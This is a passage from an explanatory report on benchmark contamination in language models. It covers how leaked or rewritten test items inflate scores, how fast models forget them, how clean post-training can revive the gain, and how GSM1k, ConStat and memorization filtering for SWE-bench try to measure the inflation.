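The control benchmark, which uses other mysteries, is meant to show whether practice on MuSR made the model better at reasoning about evidence or only taught it how MuSR stories work. The model's control score should rise only in the first case. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain *shallow* when it extends to rewritten items and to others of the same kind but no further.

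The MuSR runs could help show whether higher scores on untouched items reflect inflation or real ability, which the ETH experiment left open. Training on new stories written from the same facts raised the score by 20 points on the untouched half and by 1 point on True Detective, which is consistent with narrow learning.

But Olmo's True Detective scores are close to what it would get by guessing, which weakens the inference a good deal. On a test with four options per question, a model that solves a share p of the questions and guesses on the rest scores 25 + 75p percent. If training raised p from 2% to 6%, the score would rise by only 3 points, from 26.5% to 29.5%. The standard error on True Detective was about 3.3 points, so the control could easily miss that improvement. A model may also get better at moderately difficult mysteries and still be unable to solve any of the hard ones.

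ZebraLogic's control, ARC-Challenge, has a different problem. It asks school science questions, and there is no strong reason to expect better grid-puzzle skills to improve a model's answers. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are imperfect, and say that an unchanged control score is only weak evidence that learning didn't transfer. They recommend a control that comes from the same domain as the benchmark and on which the model scores well above chance.

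HumanEval meets both conditions. Its score rose by 11.7 points when the model trained on rewritten MBPP items, but fell by 6 points when it trained on exact copies. One possible reason for the rise is that the rewritten items were good teaching material. Opus wrote several different solutions to each exercise and was instructed to explain every line in a comment above it. If so, much of the gain on MBPP's untouched half was real improvement at writing short Python functions, and it would be a mistake to subtract it as inflation.

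Alternatively, the control may have been contaminated by the same training. MBPP and HumanEval both consist of small, standard exercises, so a rewritten item from one may well be a semantic duplicate of an item in the other. A control has to be similar enough to the benchmark that real learning raises its scores, but different enough that the leaked items don't contaminate it too. That may be hard to achieve with beginners' programming exercises.

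### Training at a realistic rate

Half of a benchmark is a lot of contamination, so the revised paper adds an experiment with a duplicate rate based on the search. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for an MBPP item were duplicates, which gives a rate of about 4 in 10,000 (0.4 × 0.001). The team therefore mixed four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples and held out another 125 mysteries. The reference model trained on 10,000 examples with no duplicates, which makes the comparison fairer than in the earlier runs.

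The three base models were Olmo-3-7B and two from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. This table gives their accuracy after 10 passes through the data, first without the duplicates and then with them. If the labels are perfect, EPG and true inflation, in points, can be calculated from those scores.

| Model | Trained half | Untouched half | EPG | True inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
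| Olmo-3-7B | 52.5 → 69.4 | 51.0 → 62.4 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4 → 73.6 | 59.0 → 68.9 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.3 → 77.6 | 63.3 → 74.7 | 1.5 | 13.4 |

Scores on the untouched half rose by 9.9 to 11.4 points in all three models, and the differences were statistically significant. Like the ETH margins of error, the significance tests don't account for variation between training runs.

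Olmo's gap is the least reliable. After five passes, its clean and contaminated versions scored about the same on untouched items, 57.4% and 56.5%. The clean version then fell to 51.0%, barely better than guessing between the two suspects in each mystery, while the contaminated one rose to 62.4%. The clean version's fall accounts for more than half of the final 11.4-point gap. A developer would probably have kept the better clean model from the fifth pass, and the contaminated model's final score is 5 points above that model's. The Qwen results don't have this problem, since both clean versions improved on untouched items between the fifth and tenth passes.

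After training on exact copies, Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on the trained half, but its 75.0% on the untouched half was almost the same as with rewritten items. EPG would be 12.5 points with exact copies and 1.5 with rewritten ones, about 12 points too low in both cases. Even a perfect semantic search would not correct this error, because most of the benefit from the rewritten mysteries extended to the untouched ones.

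The "realistic" rate deserves some caution because it comes from MBPP, whose short exercises are about as easy to duplicate by accident as benchmark items can be. Olmo's data contain no duplicates of MuSR, and the team typically found only a few duplicates per CodeForces problem. The estimate also looks high for MBPP itself. MBPP has 257 test items, so if 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicated each item, about a tenth of all training examples would duplicate some MBPP item, unless many examples duplicate several items at once.

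In the experiment, duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning set, and the models trained on the full set 10 times. Like the ETH results, these results are better evidence about the effect of heavy exposure to duplicates late in training than about how much the duplicates scattered through Olmo's data raised its published scores.

### Covering every common task

Spiesberger and colleagues raise what they call a fundamental objection to their own project, which treats a benchmark as a test of whether a model can handle problems unlike those it trained on. Developers may not need that ability if they can include examples of every common task in the training data. For example, someone who asks a model to flatten a list doesn't care whether the model was trained on a hundred similar requests, as long as the list comes back flat.

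They accept that this is a legitimate aim, but reply that developers should say openly that they have dropped the usual assumption behind test scores, that the test items are new to the model. They add that filling in the gaps between familiar examples, even perfectly, may not be the same as coping with something new.

The objection is strongest for a benchmark like MBPP, because many users want exactly the functions it tests. It is much weaker for MuSR, because hardly anyone needs help with computer-generated murder mysteries. People look at a MuSR score because they hope it indicates how well a model reasons about other things. If training on rewritten MuSR stories raises the score without improving that reasoning, it makes the benchmark less useful and helps users very little.

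## Whether contamination survives long training

The experiments on half-benchmarks and rewritten items mostly tested models right after heavy exposure. An accidental leak during pretraining is usually much milder. A question may appear in three or four documents among trillions of tokens, and the model then trains on new text for weeks or months. If the model forgets the question in that time, contamination inflates its score very little, and the small EPGs that developers report are roughly right. This is probably the best defence of clean-subset scoring, and there is good evidence for part of it.

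### How fast models forget

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, held out 10,000, and inserted each of the others into the training data at random positions, between 4 and 144 times. The gap in accuracy between inserted and held-out questions measures the effect of contamination.

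The team measured training length in multiples of the Chinchilla recommendation of about 20 training tokens per parameter. At the recommended length, a model with 774 million parameters scored 64.8% on questions it had seen four times and 49.2% on the held-out ones. Longer training shrank the gap. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies raised the score by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla length but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla length.

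In those runs the copies were spread over the whole of training. To observe forgetting directly, the team put all the copies into one early stretch of a run and then continued with clean text. After one more Chinchilla length of training, the accuracy gap remained for every number of copies, but after five it had disappeared. (*Train Once, Answer All*, which repeated the experiment, describes the original result as leaving a significant effect at 144 copies.) The later text has to be new, because when the team repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, forgetting stalled before the effect was gone.

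The largest test used OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version and added four copies each of HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PIQA to its training data, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued normal training for 25,000 steps, or 13% of what remained, 87% of the gain had disappeared. Scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy were no longer significantly different from the clean ones, while about 2 points of the gain remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

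Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − γλ. The fraction of an early update that remains in the weights after many steps is the product of these factors. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, that fraction falls to 1% after about 150,000 steps.

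In the experiments, models forgot faster than this product predicts, so the team used it as a cautious estimate of forgetting in training runs too large to repeat. By that estimate, OLMo-7B has forgotten roughly the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The Llama figure isn't very reassuring about contamination, since about 90% of randomly scattered copies of benchmark examples would fall in the rest of the data. Llama 3 405B may well have forgotten many of those too, but the team tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

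### Why the same leak can be large or negligible

Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, try to reconcile these results with the many experiments in which leaks raised scores a lot. They argue that memorization depends on the model's capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and on what they call incentive, meaning how much the model can reduce its training loss (its error in predicting the training text) by memorizing the test. They treat the share of benchmark tokens in the training data as a dose and the benchmark score as the response, with model size determining how strong the response is.

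The same contamination can make up very different shares of the training data. One copy of 10,000 benchmark questions is roughly half a million tokens. That is about one token in 31,000 in the Chinchilla-length run of the 774-million-parameter model, but one in 30 million in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 3's.

But the models trained on such corpora are also much larger. Llama 3 70B trained for more than 10 times the Chinchilla length, while the 405B model, with the same amount of data, reached only about twice that length. In the forgetting experiments, 12 copies still raised the smallest model's score by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla length. Llama 3 405B has about 3,300 times as many parameters as that model, and 12 copies would make up a share of its training data about 3,000 times smaller. Experiments on small models can't show which of these two differences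 matters more.

In the tests that inserted copies of MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training on more new text weakens the effect of contamination. When they trained some of those models for up to 16 times the Chinchilla length, clean models got better at predicting the MATH solutions, while heavily contaminated ones got worse. With 1,000 copies in the training data, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the model pick words more randomly, cut its score by a factor of about 40, because one wrong word can stop it from reproducing a memorized solution.

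### Timing, copies and model size

Experiments on translation show more clearly how these factors combine. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They inserted WMT'23, the 2023 test set from an annual translation competition, at different points in training and in 1, 10 or 100 copies. The clean and contaminated versions started from the same partly trained model, which reduces chance differences between them. They used the following year's test set, WMT'24, as a control benchmark.

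These are the BLEU scores for English to German when the copies came late, 90% of the way through training:

| Copies of WMT'23 | 1B, WMT'23 | 1B, WMT'24 | 8B, WMT'23 | 8B, WMT'24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 31.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 34.3 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 25.6 | 18.6 | 40.6 | 25.9 |
| 100 | 28.7 | 19.2 | 47.6 | 26.1 |

The larger model gained more from the same leak. It also gained more on average across languages, where its score inflation was about 2.5 times the smaller model's. A single copy of the leaked data raised the larger model's WMT'23 score by 3.4 points.

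Scores on the control test, WMT'24, also rose. With one inserted copy, the 8B model gained 1.1 points on it, a third of its gain on the leaked test. With 100 copies, it gained 2.1 points on WMT'24 and 16.6 on the leaked test. As in the ETH experiment, the model seems to have learned most of what it could use elsewhere from the first copy, while later copies mainly added memorization. The WMT'24 gain may be a real improvement, since the inserted text was good translations in the test's exact format.

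Copies of only the source text or only the translation had small and inconsistent effects. GPT-3's German matches were also one-sided, so the score gap there probably had more to do with difficulty than with leaked text.

The timing of the copies made a large difference. When 100 copies came early in training, the 8B model's German-to-English score rose to about 70, then fell to about 40 over roughly the next 100,000 steps. The clean model's final score was 33.6. Late copies produced a smaller spike but a larger final gain. Copies spread evenly between 30% and 90% of training usually left the largest gain, and Bordt and colleagues also found that evenly spaced repetition was the hardest to forget.

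In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included inserted texts, among them questions from five standard benchmarks. In their 1-billion-parameter models, inserting the texts in the last quarter of training left more of them memorized than spreading them evenly throughout. Inserting them in the first quarter left no memorization that they could detect.

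In all three studies, models most easily forgot benchmark questions that appeared in a burst early in training. Accidental leaks are rarely concentrated like this, because developers usually shuffle their pretraining data, so copies of a question can appear at any point. Experiments that insert all the copies at once and then train on clean text for a long time therefore make forgetting easier than it would usually be after an accidental leak.

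### Clean post-training can bring the gain back

The forgetting experiments also stop at the end of pretraining, but most people use models that have had further training to follow instructions and solve problems. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* examined this later stage in four small models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. The team first trained each model on another 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. In the contaminated versions, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. The "clean" versions lacked these copies, but their original training may have included some of the questions.

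The contaminated versions' scores jumped at first, then fell back to about the level of the clean versions' scores. A developer who compared them at that point would have concluded that the leak was harmless.

The team then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training sets, which contain no test questions. They trained some copies with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, and others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In GRPO training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct results and the right format.

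After either kind of training, the contaminated versions were ahead again. The gap reached 4 points and was more than 2 points in every reported case except one (the smallest Qwen model after fine-tuning, on GSM8K). The team concluded that the leaked information had been hidden rather than erased.

Each gap is too small to rely on by itself. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so for models that answer about half of them correctly, the study's formula gives a margin of error of nearly 4 points on the difference. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs. The gap reopened in both model families and on both benchmarks, which is better evidence than any single gap.

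When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's training set, models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set got better at predicting its solutions, and models that had seen more got worse. The heavily contaminated models apparently lost memorized solutions faster than they learned to solve new problems.

The two studies are compatible, since five copies is below that threshold. They also made different comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a contaminated model before and after fine-tuning, while the post-training study compared a contaminated model with a clean one that had the same fine-tuning.

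### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on other tests

The post-training study used GSMPlus as a control for GSM8K and HumanEval for MBPP. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models' advantage grew on the leaked benchmarks but not on the controls. After reinforcement learning, it grew on both, though less on the controls. For fine-tuned models, the difference between the GSM8K advantage and the GSMPlus advantage increased with model size, while for models trained with GRPO it shrank and even became negative.

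The team interprets this to mean that fine-tuning brings out memorized answers and reinforcement learning turns the leaked material into more general skill. That is plausible, because a model that has to write its own solutions can't simply copy the training examples.

But the controls are not very independent of the leaked tests. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so a model that remembers how to solve the original has an advantage on the edited version. HumanEval is also very similar to MBPP. A gain on these controls shows that the benefit extends beyond the exact leaked questions, but it may not extend to mathematics or programming in general.

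### Which studies scored untouched questions

Only some of these experiments could test the separate question of whether a leak raises scores on the rest of the same benchmark. The translation study, the post-training study, the MATH experiments and the OLMo-7B experiment inserted whole test sets, so they had no uncontaminated questions to score.

Bordt and colleagues tested their small models on 10,000 held-out questions. A heavily contaminated model, which got more than 97% of the inserted questions right, scored 42.2% on the held-out ones, and a clean model scored 41.9%. With that many questions, a lift of more than about 2 points would probably have shown up. The gap between inserted and held-out questions therefore measures the whole effect of the leak here.

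However, the team had first removed near-duplicates so that seeing one question in training couldn't help a model answer another. Their filter discarded 7,386 of 16,113 PIQA questions, for instance. Two PIQA questions ask how to close a cabinet, with "push the door shut" and "shut the door" as the right answers. The ordinary benchmark still contains such pairs, and if only one of the two is flagged, the leak may also help the model answer the other, which counts as clean.

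Wei and colleagues also held out some questions in their experiments, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models mostly did not improve on these questions, apart from small gains on PopQA (short factual questions) and in some HellaSwag runs. PopQA was the only one of the five benchmarks where the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one, so the gain there may come from learning the format.

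On WinoGrande, contamination made the models worse on questions they had not seen. The benchmark includes pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, and the models did particularly badly on a sentence when they had seen the other one in its pair. A model that has memorized one sentence may give the same answer for the other. When contamination lowers the clean-subset score in this way, EPG overstates the inflation.

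These results are good evidence that copies scattered through pretraining data often do little to raise scores on the rest of a benchmark, unlike the concentrated copies in the fine-tuning experiments. But they all come from models without post-training. None of the experiments described here scored uncontaminated questions after clean fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which is when the leak's effect returned in the post-training study.

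### What a small EPG can mean

The results of a contamination check on a base model, which has had only pretraining, may not hold for the released version. The analyses of GPT-3, Llama 1 and Pythia all concerned base models. Repeating the check on the released model takes little work, since the developer already has the list of flagged questions and only needs to search the post-training data for new leaks.

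Repeating the check may still miss part of the returning gain, because EPG rises if post-training helps only with the flagged questions but can stay small if it helps with the others too. The gains on GSMPlus after reinforcement learning make this broader improvement worth testing for, but they don't show what would have happened on untouched GSM8K questions. A small EPG on a released model can therefore mean either that later training has erased the leak's effect or that the leak has raised the scores on both subsets.

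A developer can test whether a model forgets test questions during training. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes inserting some test questions into the training data a known number of times and holding others out. The developer can then compare the finished model's familiarity with each group, for example by measuring how well it predicts the questions' wording. For the 8B Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best such measure rated an MMLU question seen once in training as more familiar than an unseen one 56% of the time, barely better than chance. For questions repeated at least 64 times, it was right nearly every time.

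This would show whether a few copies had left a detectable trace in that model, but not whether they had raised its scores on other questions. The team deliberately excludes such gains from its correction and treats them as part of generalization. Its simulations take the results for uncontaminated questions from the clean model, so they could not show any such gains.

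## GSM1k and ConStat: measuring inflation against a second benchmark

A small EPG can hide a gain that flagged and clean questions share. An evaluator can sometimes tell whether it does by comparing the model's scores on the public benchmark and on a second benchmark that the model can't have trained on. The evaluator doesn't need to search the training data or sort the questions, so both developers and outsiders can use this method.

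### What the gap contains

Let A be the model's score on the whole public benchmark and B the score it would have had without contamination, so the true inflation is A − B. Let R be the model's score on the second benchmark, and R₀ the score it would have had there without contamination. Then

A − R = true inflation + (B − R₀) − (R − R₀)

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks. The second bracket is any gain the leak also produced on the second benchmark. The formula doesn't contain the contaminated share c or any labels. Any lift on the clean items is part of A, so the gap includes it unless the second benchmark gets the same lift.

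That depends on how similar the two benchmarks are. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the leak raised the score from 60% to 71%, with 80% on the 400 leaked items and 65% on the rest. Suppose that the model also recognizes reworded versions of the leaked questions, that the practice helps only with questions in this benchmark's style, and that every second benchmark is equally difficult. The gap could then be 0, 6 or 11 points:

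| Second benchmark | What still helps the model there | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same questions, reworded | Leaked answers and practice with the style | 71% | 0 |
| New questions of the same kind | Practice with the style | 65% | 6 |
| A different test of the same ability | Nothing | 60% | 11 |

New questions of the same kind give the same 6 points as EPG, because the model has not seen them, just as it has not seen the clean items. They solve the labelling problem but still miss the shared lift. A different test of the same ability, like the control benchmarks in the fine-tuning studies, can capture all 11 points, but it is the hardest to match for difficulty.

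The choice can matter a lot. If the ETH team's Llama-3.1-8B had scored as well on new problems in GSM8K's style as on the half of GSM8K it hadn't trained on, the gap would have been less than 1 point, although the true inflation was 16 points.

### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe GSM1k, the best-known set of new questions, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their company, Scale AI, paid people to write the 1,205 problems, which imitate those in GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent a new one that took a given number of steps and used only basic arithmetic. Writers could not use language models.

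A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This check and a quality audit reduced the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new answers tended to be larger numbers than GSM8K's, so the team dropped another 170 problems to bring the two sets closer. The team paid annotators about $180,000 in total, or roughly $150 per finished problem.

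The team tested 63 models in 2024. Some of the results are below, with scores in percent and gaps in percentage points. The last column shows the gap with another prompt, which used solved examples from outside GSM8K and asked for the answer in a slightly different form.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
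| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The largest drop was 8 points, and the leading models of the time dropped very little. Most of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. This pattern is better evidence of inflation than any single model's drop, because the standard error of a drop is about 2 points for a model that solves half the problems.

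The prompt also matters a lot for some models. DeepSeek-Math scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the other one, so the first score probably reflects answer format more than arithmetic. Its gap went from −3.1 to 6.4 points. The pattern across model families was similar with both prompts, but a single model's gap can depend on the choice of prompt, which has nothing to do with contamination.

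The figures also changed between versions of the paper. In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13 points on 1,250 problems, a result that some people still quote although the final version superseded it. Phi-3 dropped by almost 10 points in the May version, but its variants dropped by only 1.1 to 4.4 points in the final one. For the final version, the team raised the limit on response length from 256 to 1,000 tokens because the old limit had cut off some models before they finished their reasoning.

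GSM1k is mostly of historical interest now. The best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K in mid-2024, which leaves little room for inflation. GSM1k's problems are also now public, on Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

### Were the new problems equally hard?

The team ran three checks. In the first, 19 people saw four GSM8K problems and one new problem, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is good evidence that the problems look alike, but similar-looking problems can differ in difficulty.

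In the second check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. That is about 60 problems per benchmark in total, too few to rule out a difference of several points. In the third check, two language models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both benchmarks. But one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either, so its scores would hardly differ even if one benchmark were harder.

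The strong models GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash all did slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8k, which is better evidence that the new problems were probably no harder in general. Discarding problems on which two people disagreed may have removed some of the difficult ones. If GSM1k is slightly easier than GSM8k, the published gaps understate the inflation a little.

A problem set can still be harder for some models than for others. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores could come from memorization, from GSM1k being harder in some way that nobody matched, or from models overfitting to GSM8K's surface conventions. It suggests first checking whether superficial features alone can distinguish the two sets.

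### Signs of memorization

If memorized questions caused the gaps, models with larger gaps should also find GSM8K's text more familiar. Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity by the probability that each model assigned to the text of the test set, adjusted for length. The rank correlation with the gap was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the *squared* correlation, which would make the correlation itself 0.6. But a correlation of 0.6 has a p-value of 0.03 only with about 13 models, and the study tested many more open ones than that.)

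A model's familiarity with the test set is fairly weakly linked to the size of its gap. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x22B were at opposite extremes of familiarity but had similar gaps. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, although its familiarity with the test set was relatively low. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about GSM8K's solutions but not the questions. The Llemma models' published training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet the models had almost no gap. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, for example by choosing the training checkpoint that does best on the benchmark.

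Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why leading models had almost no gap: their developers may have cleaned the data better, or the models may be able to solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. They favour the second reason because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for Mistral to clean the data for just one model. That reasoning seems right, but both the training data and the prompts used in the tests could have made GSM8K's style familiar to every model, and any gain from that familiarity would raise scores on both GSM8K and GSM1k.

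### New exams as a cheaper source

Writing a thousand matched problems is expensive, but some exams have new questions every year. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) uses JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the 2025 questions than on those from 2019 to 2024, o3 scored 4.7 points lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.3 points lower. Open models scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher.

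With only 190 new questions, each of the drops could easily be noise. Exam writers also don't keep difficulty exactly constant from year to year. The open models' scores suggest that the 2025 exam wasn't harder overall, but those models were about 30 points behind the leading ones, so their scores are weak evidence about the questions that only the leading models could solve. Comparing a model with other models in this way is still a good idea, and ConStat turns it into a statistical test.

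### How ConStat corrects for difficulty

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) define contamination by its effect. They call a model contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its score on a similar benchmark would predict, given how other models do on both. Under this definition, even training on every test question doesn't count as contamination if the model gains nothing from it, and tuning a model to the benchmark in some other way can count even if the model never saw the test.

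The test has four steps:

1. Choose a second benchmark and a set of reference models. The team used 20 models from established developers, plus an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. Run the reference models on both benchmarks and sort the scores on each from lowest to highest. Pair the lowest score on one with the lowest on the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Then fit a smooth curve through the pairs.
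3. Use the curve to convert the target model's score on the second benchmark into an expected score on the public one. The estimated inflation is the actual score minus the expected score.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and the reference models. The spread of the results gives a p-value.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark. The curve converts this to an expected 37% on the public benchmark, which is harder. The model actually scores 72% on the public benchmark, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Comparing 72% directly with 60% would have given only 12 points.

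ConStat used all three kinds of second benchmark from the table above. Rephrased questions, written by GPT-4 Turbo, reveal only gains that depend on the exact wording. New questions of the same kind, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, reveal gains limited to particular questions, even if the model still recognizes those questions when they are rephrased. A different benchmark for the same ability, such as MathQA for GSM8K, can also reveal gains limited to one benchmark's style.

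### What the validation measured

To test ConStat, the team contaminated models by fine-tuning them on half of a benchmark or on rephrased versions of it. Using new questions of the same kind, ConStat detected 98% of 61 such models. The best rival method detected 71%, even though the team had tuned it on questions known to be clean.

ConStat's estimates of the size of the effect were also very close to the true values (r² = 0.94). Each true value was the gap between a model's scores on the half it had trained on and the half it hadn't, so any gain shared by both halves cancels out. The result therefore shows that ConStat can estimate, without access to the training data, roughly the same difference that a perfectly labelled clean subset would give. This is very useful to outsiders, but it doesn't validate the method for shared gains.

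### What ConStat found in released models

None of the reference models scored significantly lower on rephrased questions. Using new questions of the same kind, ConStat found inflation of 8.3 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, 7.6 for Llama-3-70B on ARC, and about 3 to 4 for three models on HellaSwag. Yi-34B's scores were inflated by about 6 points on both ARC and HellaSwag. Three 7-billion-parameter models at the top of a public leaderboard each had GSM8K scores inflated by about 7 points, possibly because their makers had chosen among many versions by benchmark score.

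GSM1k's results differ from ConStat's for some of the models that both tested. Mistral-7B's gap on GSM1k was 2.7 points, with a margin of error of nearly 4, while ConStat's 95% lower bound for the model was 4.5. The two results are compatible if the true figure is about 5 or 6. Phi-2 had a clear gap of 6.3 points on GSM1k, but no significant inflation on ConStat's synthetic questions.

The estimates from different benchmarks were much larger and harder to interpret. Phi-2 scored 58.9% on GSM8K, and ConStat attributed 39.5 of those points to inflation because Phi-2 did so badly on MathQA. The team treats this figure with caution because MathQA required the model to choose an option immediately, while GSM8K let it write out its reasoning first. A small model trained to reason step by step would show a large gap even if it had never seen GSM8K. Different benchmarks are therefore the best at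 detecting a shared lift, but their results are also the easiest to confuse with ordinary differences between tests.

### When the reference models are contaminated too

The curve can correct for difficulty only if the reference models' own scores are not inflated. Suppose leaked GSM8K problems had raised every reference model's score by 10 points. The curve would include those 10 points, and a target model with the same gain would appear to have no inflation.

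Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral-7B from the set. This test can detect a model that differs from the rest, but not a gain that all the models share. They reply that a relative measure is enough because people mainly use benchmarks to compare models. That is fair for ranking, but not for someone who needs to know whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

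A similar problem arises when a new model scores higher than every reference model. The curve has no data at that level, so the expected score is an extrapolation. The synthetic questions are also biased, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote them and they are probably easier for it than for other models. The team therefore considers the results for GPT-4 Turbo unreliable.

### A 4-point gap that lost its significance

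Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MATHCONSTRUCT*, applied the approach to 121 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object, such as a matrix with certain properties. GPT-4o reworded the problems, and the team compared 12 models' scores on the two versions. Most did about equally well on both, but OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 points higher on the original wording (margin of error 3.6 points).

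Taken alone, that gap is barely significant. But with 12 models, there is a good chance that at least one will pass a 5% test by luck. The team used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and the gap was no longer significant.

The margin of 3.6 points is two standard errors, so the standard error is 1.8 points. To pass the corrected significance threshold of about 0.4%, o1-mini would have needed a gap of roughly 5 points. The test would detect a true gap 80% of the time only if the gap were nearly 7 points. Since o1-mini solved only 27% of the benchmark, the test might miss an effect that accounted for a quarter of its score. Rewording can also only reveal gains tied to the original wording. The team did not run the comparison on o1 or o3-mini, the two models with the highest scores.

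### Errors that cancel in the average

All of these gaps are differences between average scores, which can hide large differences on individual questions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in methods that try to suppress memorized answers while a model is responding. Researchers usually judge such a method by comparing the treated model's average score with a clean model's on the same questions, and if the two match, they conclude that the treatment has restored the model's real ability.

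For each question q, let Δ(q) be the treated model's probability of solving it minus the clean model's. The usual measure is the absolute value of the average Δ(q). If Δ(q) is +20 points on half of the questions and −20 points on the other half, the differences cancel and this measure is 0. Hou and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of Δ(q), which gives 20 points.

They tested this on a Llama-2-7B they had trained on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, with 50 responses per question. One earlier method, LNE-blocking, reduced the gap between the averages from 32.4 points to 2.1, but individual questions were still off by 18.8 points on average. The method had left 10.4 points of inflation in place and pushed other questions down by 8.4 points, and these errors mostly cancelled in the averages.

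Even the question-by-question average can be misleading, because a clean model often has almost no chance of solving many questions. A fake treatment that makes the model fail every question was off by an average of 21.9 points, compared with 37.9 for no treatment. The team's final measure groups questions by how often the clean model solves them and gives each group equal weight. On this measure, the fake treatment comes last, and LNE-blocking is only slightly better than no treatment.

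This is a more serious problem for treatments than for ordinary estimates of inflation. In the untreated model, contamination raised scores by 35.2 points and lowered them by only 2.8, and random variation between samples could explain much of the 2.8. Cancellation would matter more if a leak helped with some questions and hurt with others, as it did in the Hubble models on WinoGrande. GSM1k and ConStat can't check for such cancellation when the second benchmark consists of new questions, because they have no clean model to compare with on the original ones.

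## Claude Mythos Preview: filtering SWE-bench by signs of memorization

A new programming task probably takes much more work to write than an arithmetic problem for GSM1k, because it needs a working code base and tests that distinguish a correct fix from a wrong one. Developers have therefore often kept the existing programming benchmarks and tried to discount the leaked tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic did this by looking for signs of memorization in the model's submitted solutions, instead of searching its training data for the tasks.

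### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench turns old software fixes into test tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task comes from a bug report or feature request that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The model gets the text of the report or request and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The changed code has to pass all of them. The fix that the project's developers wrote is called the gold patch.

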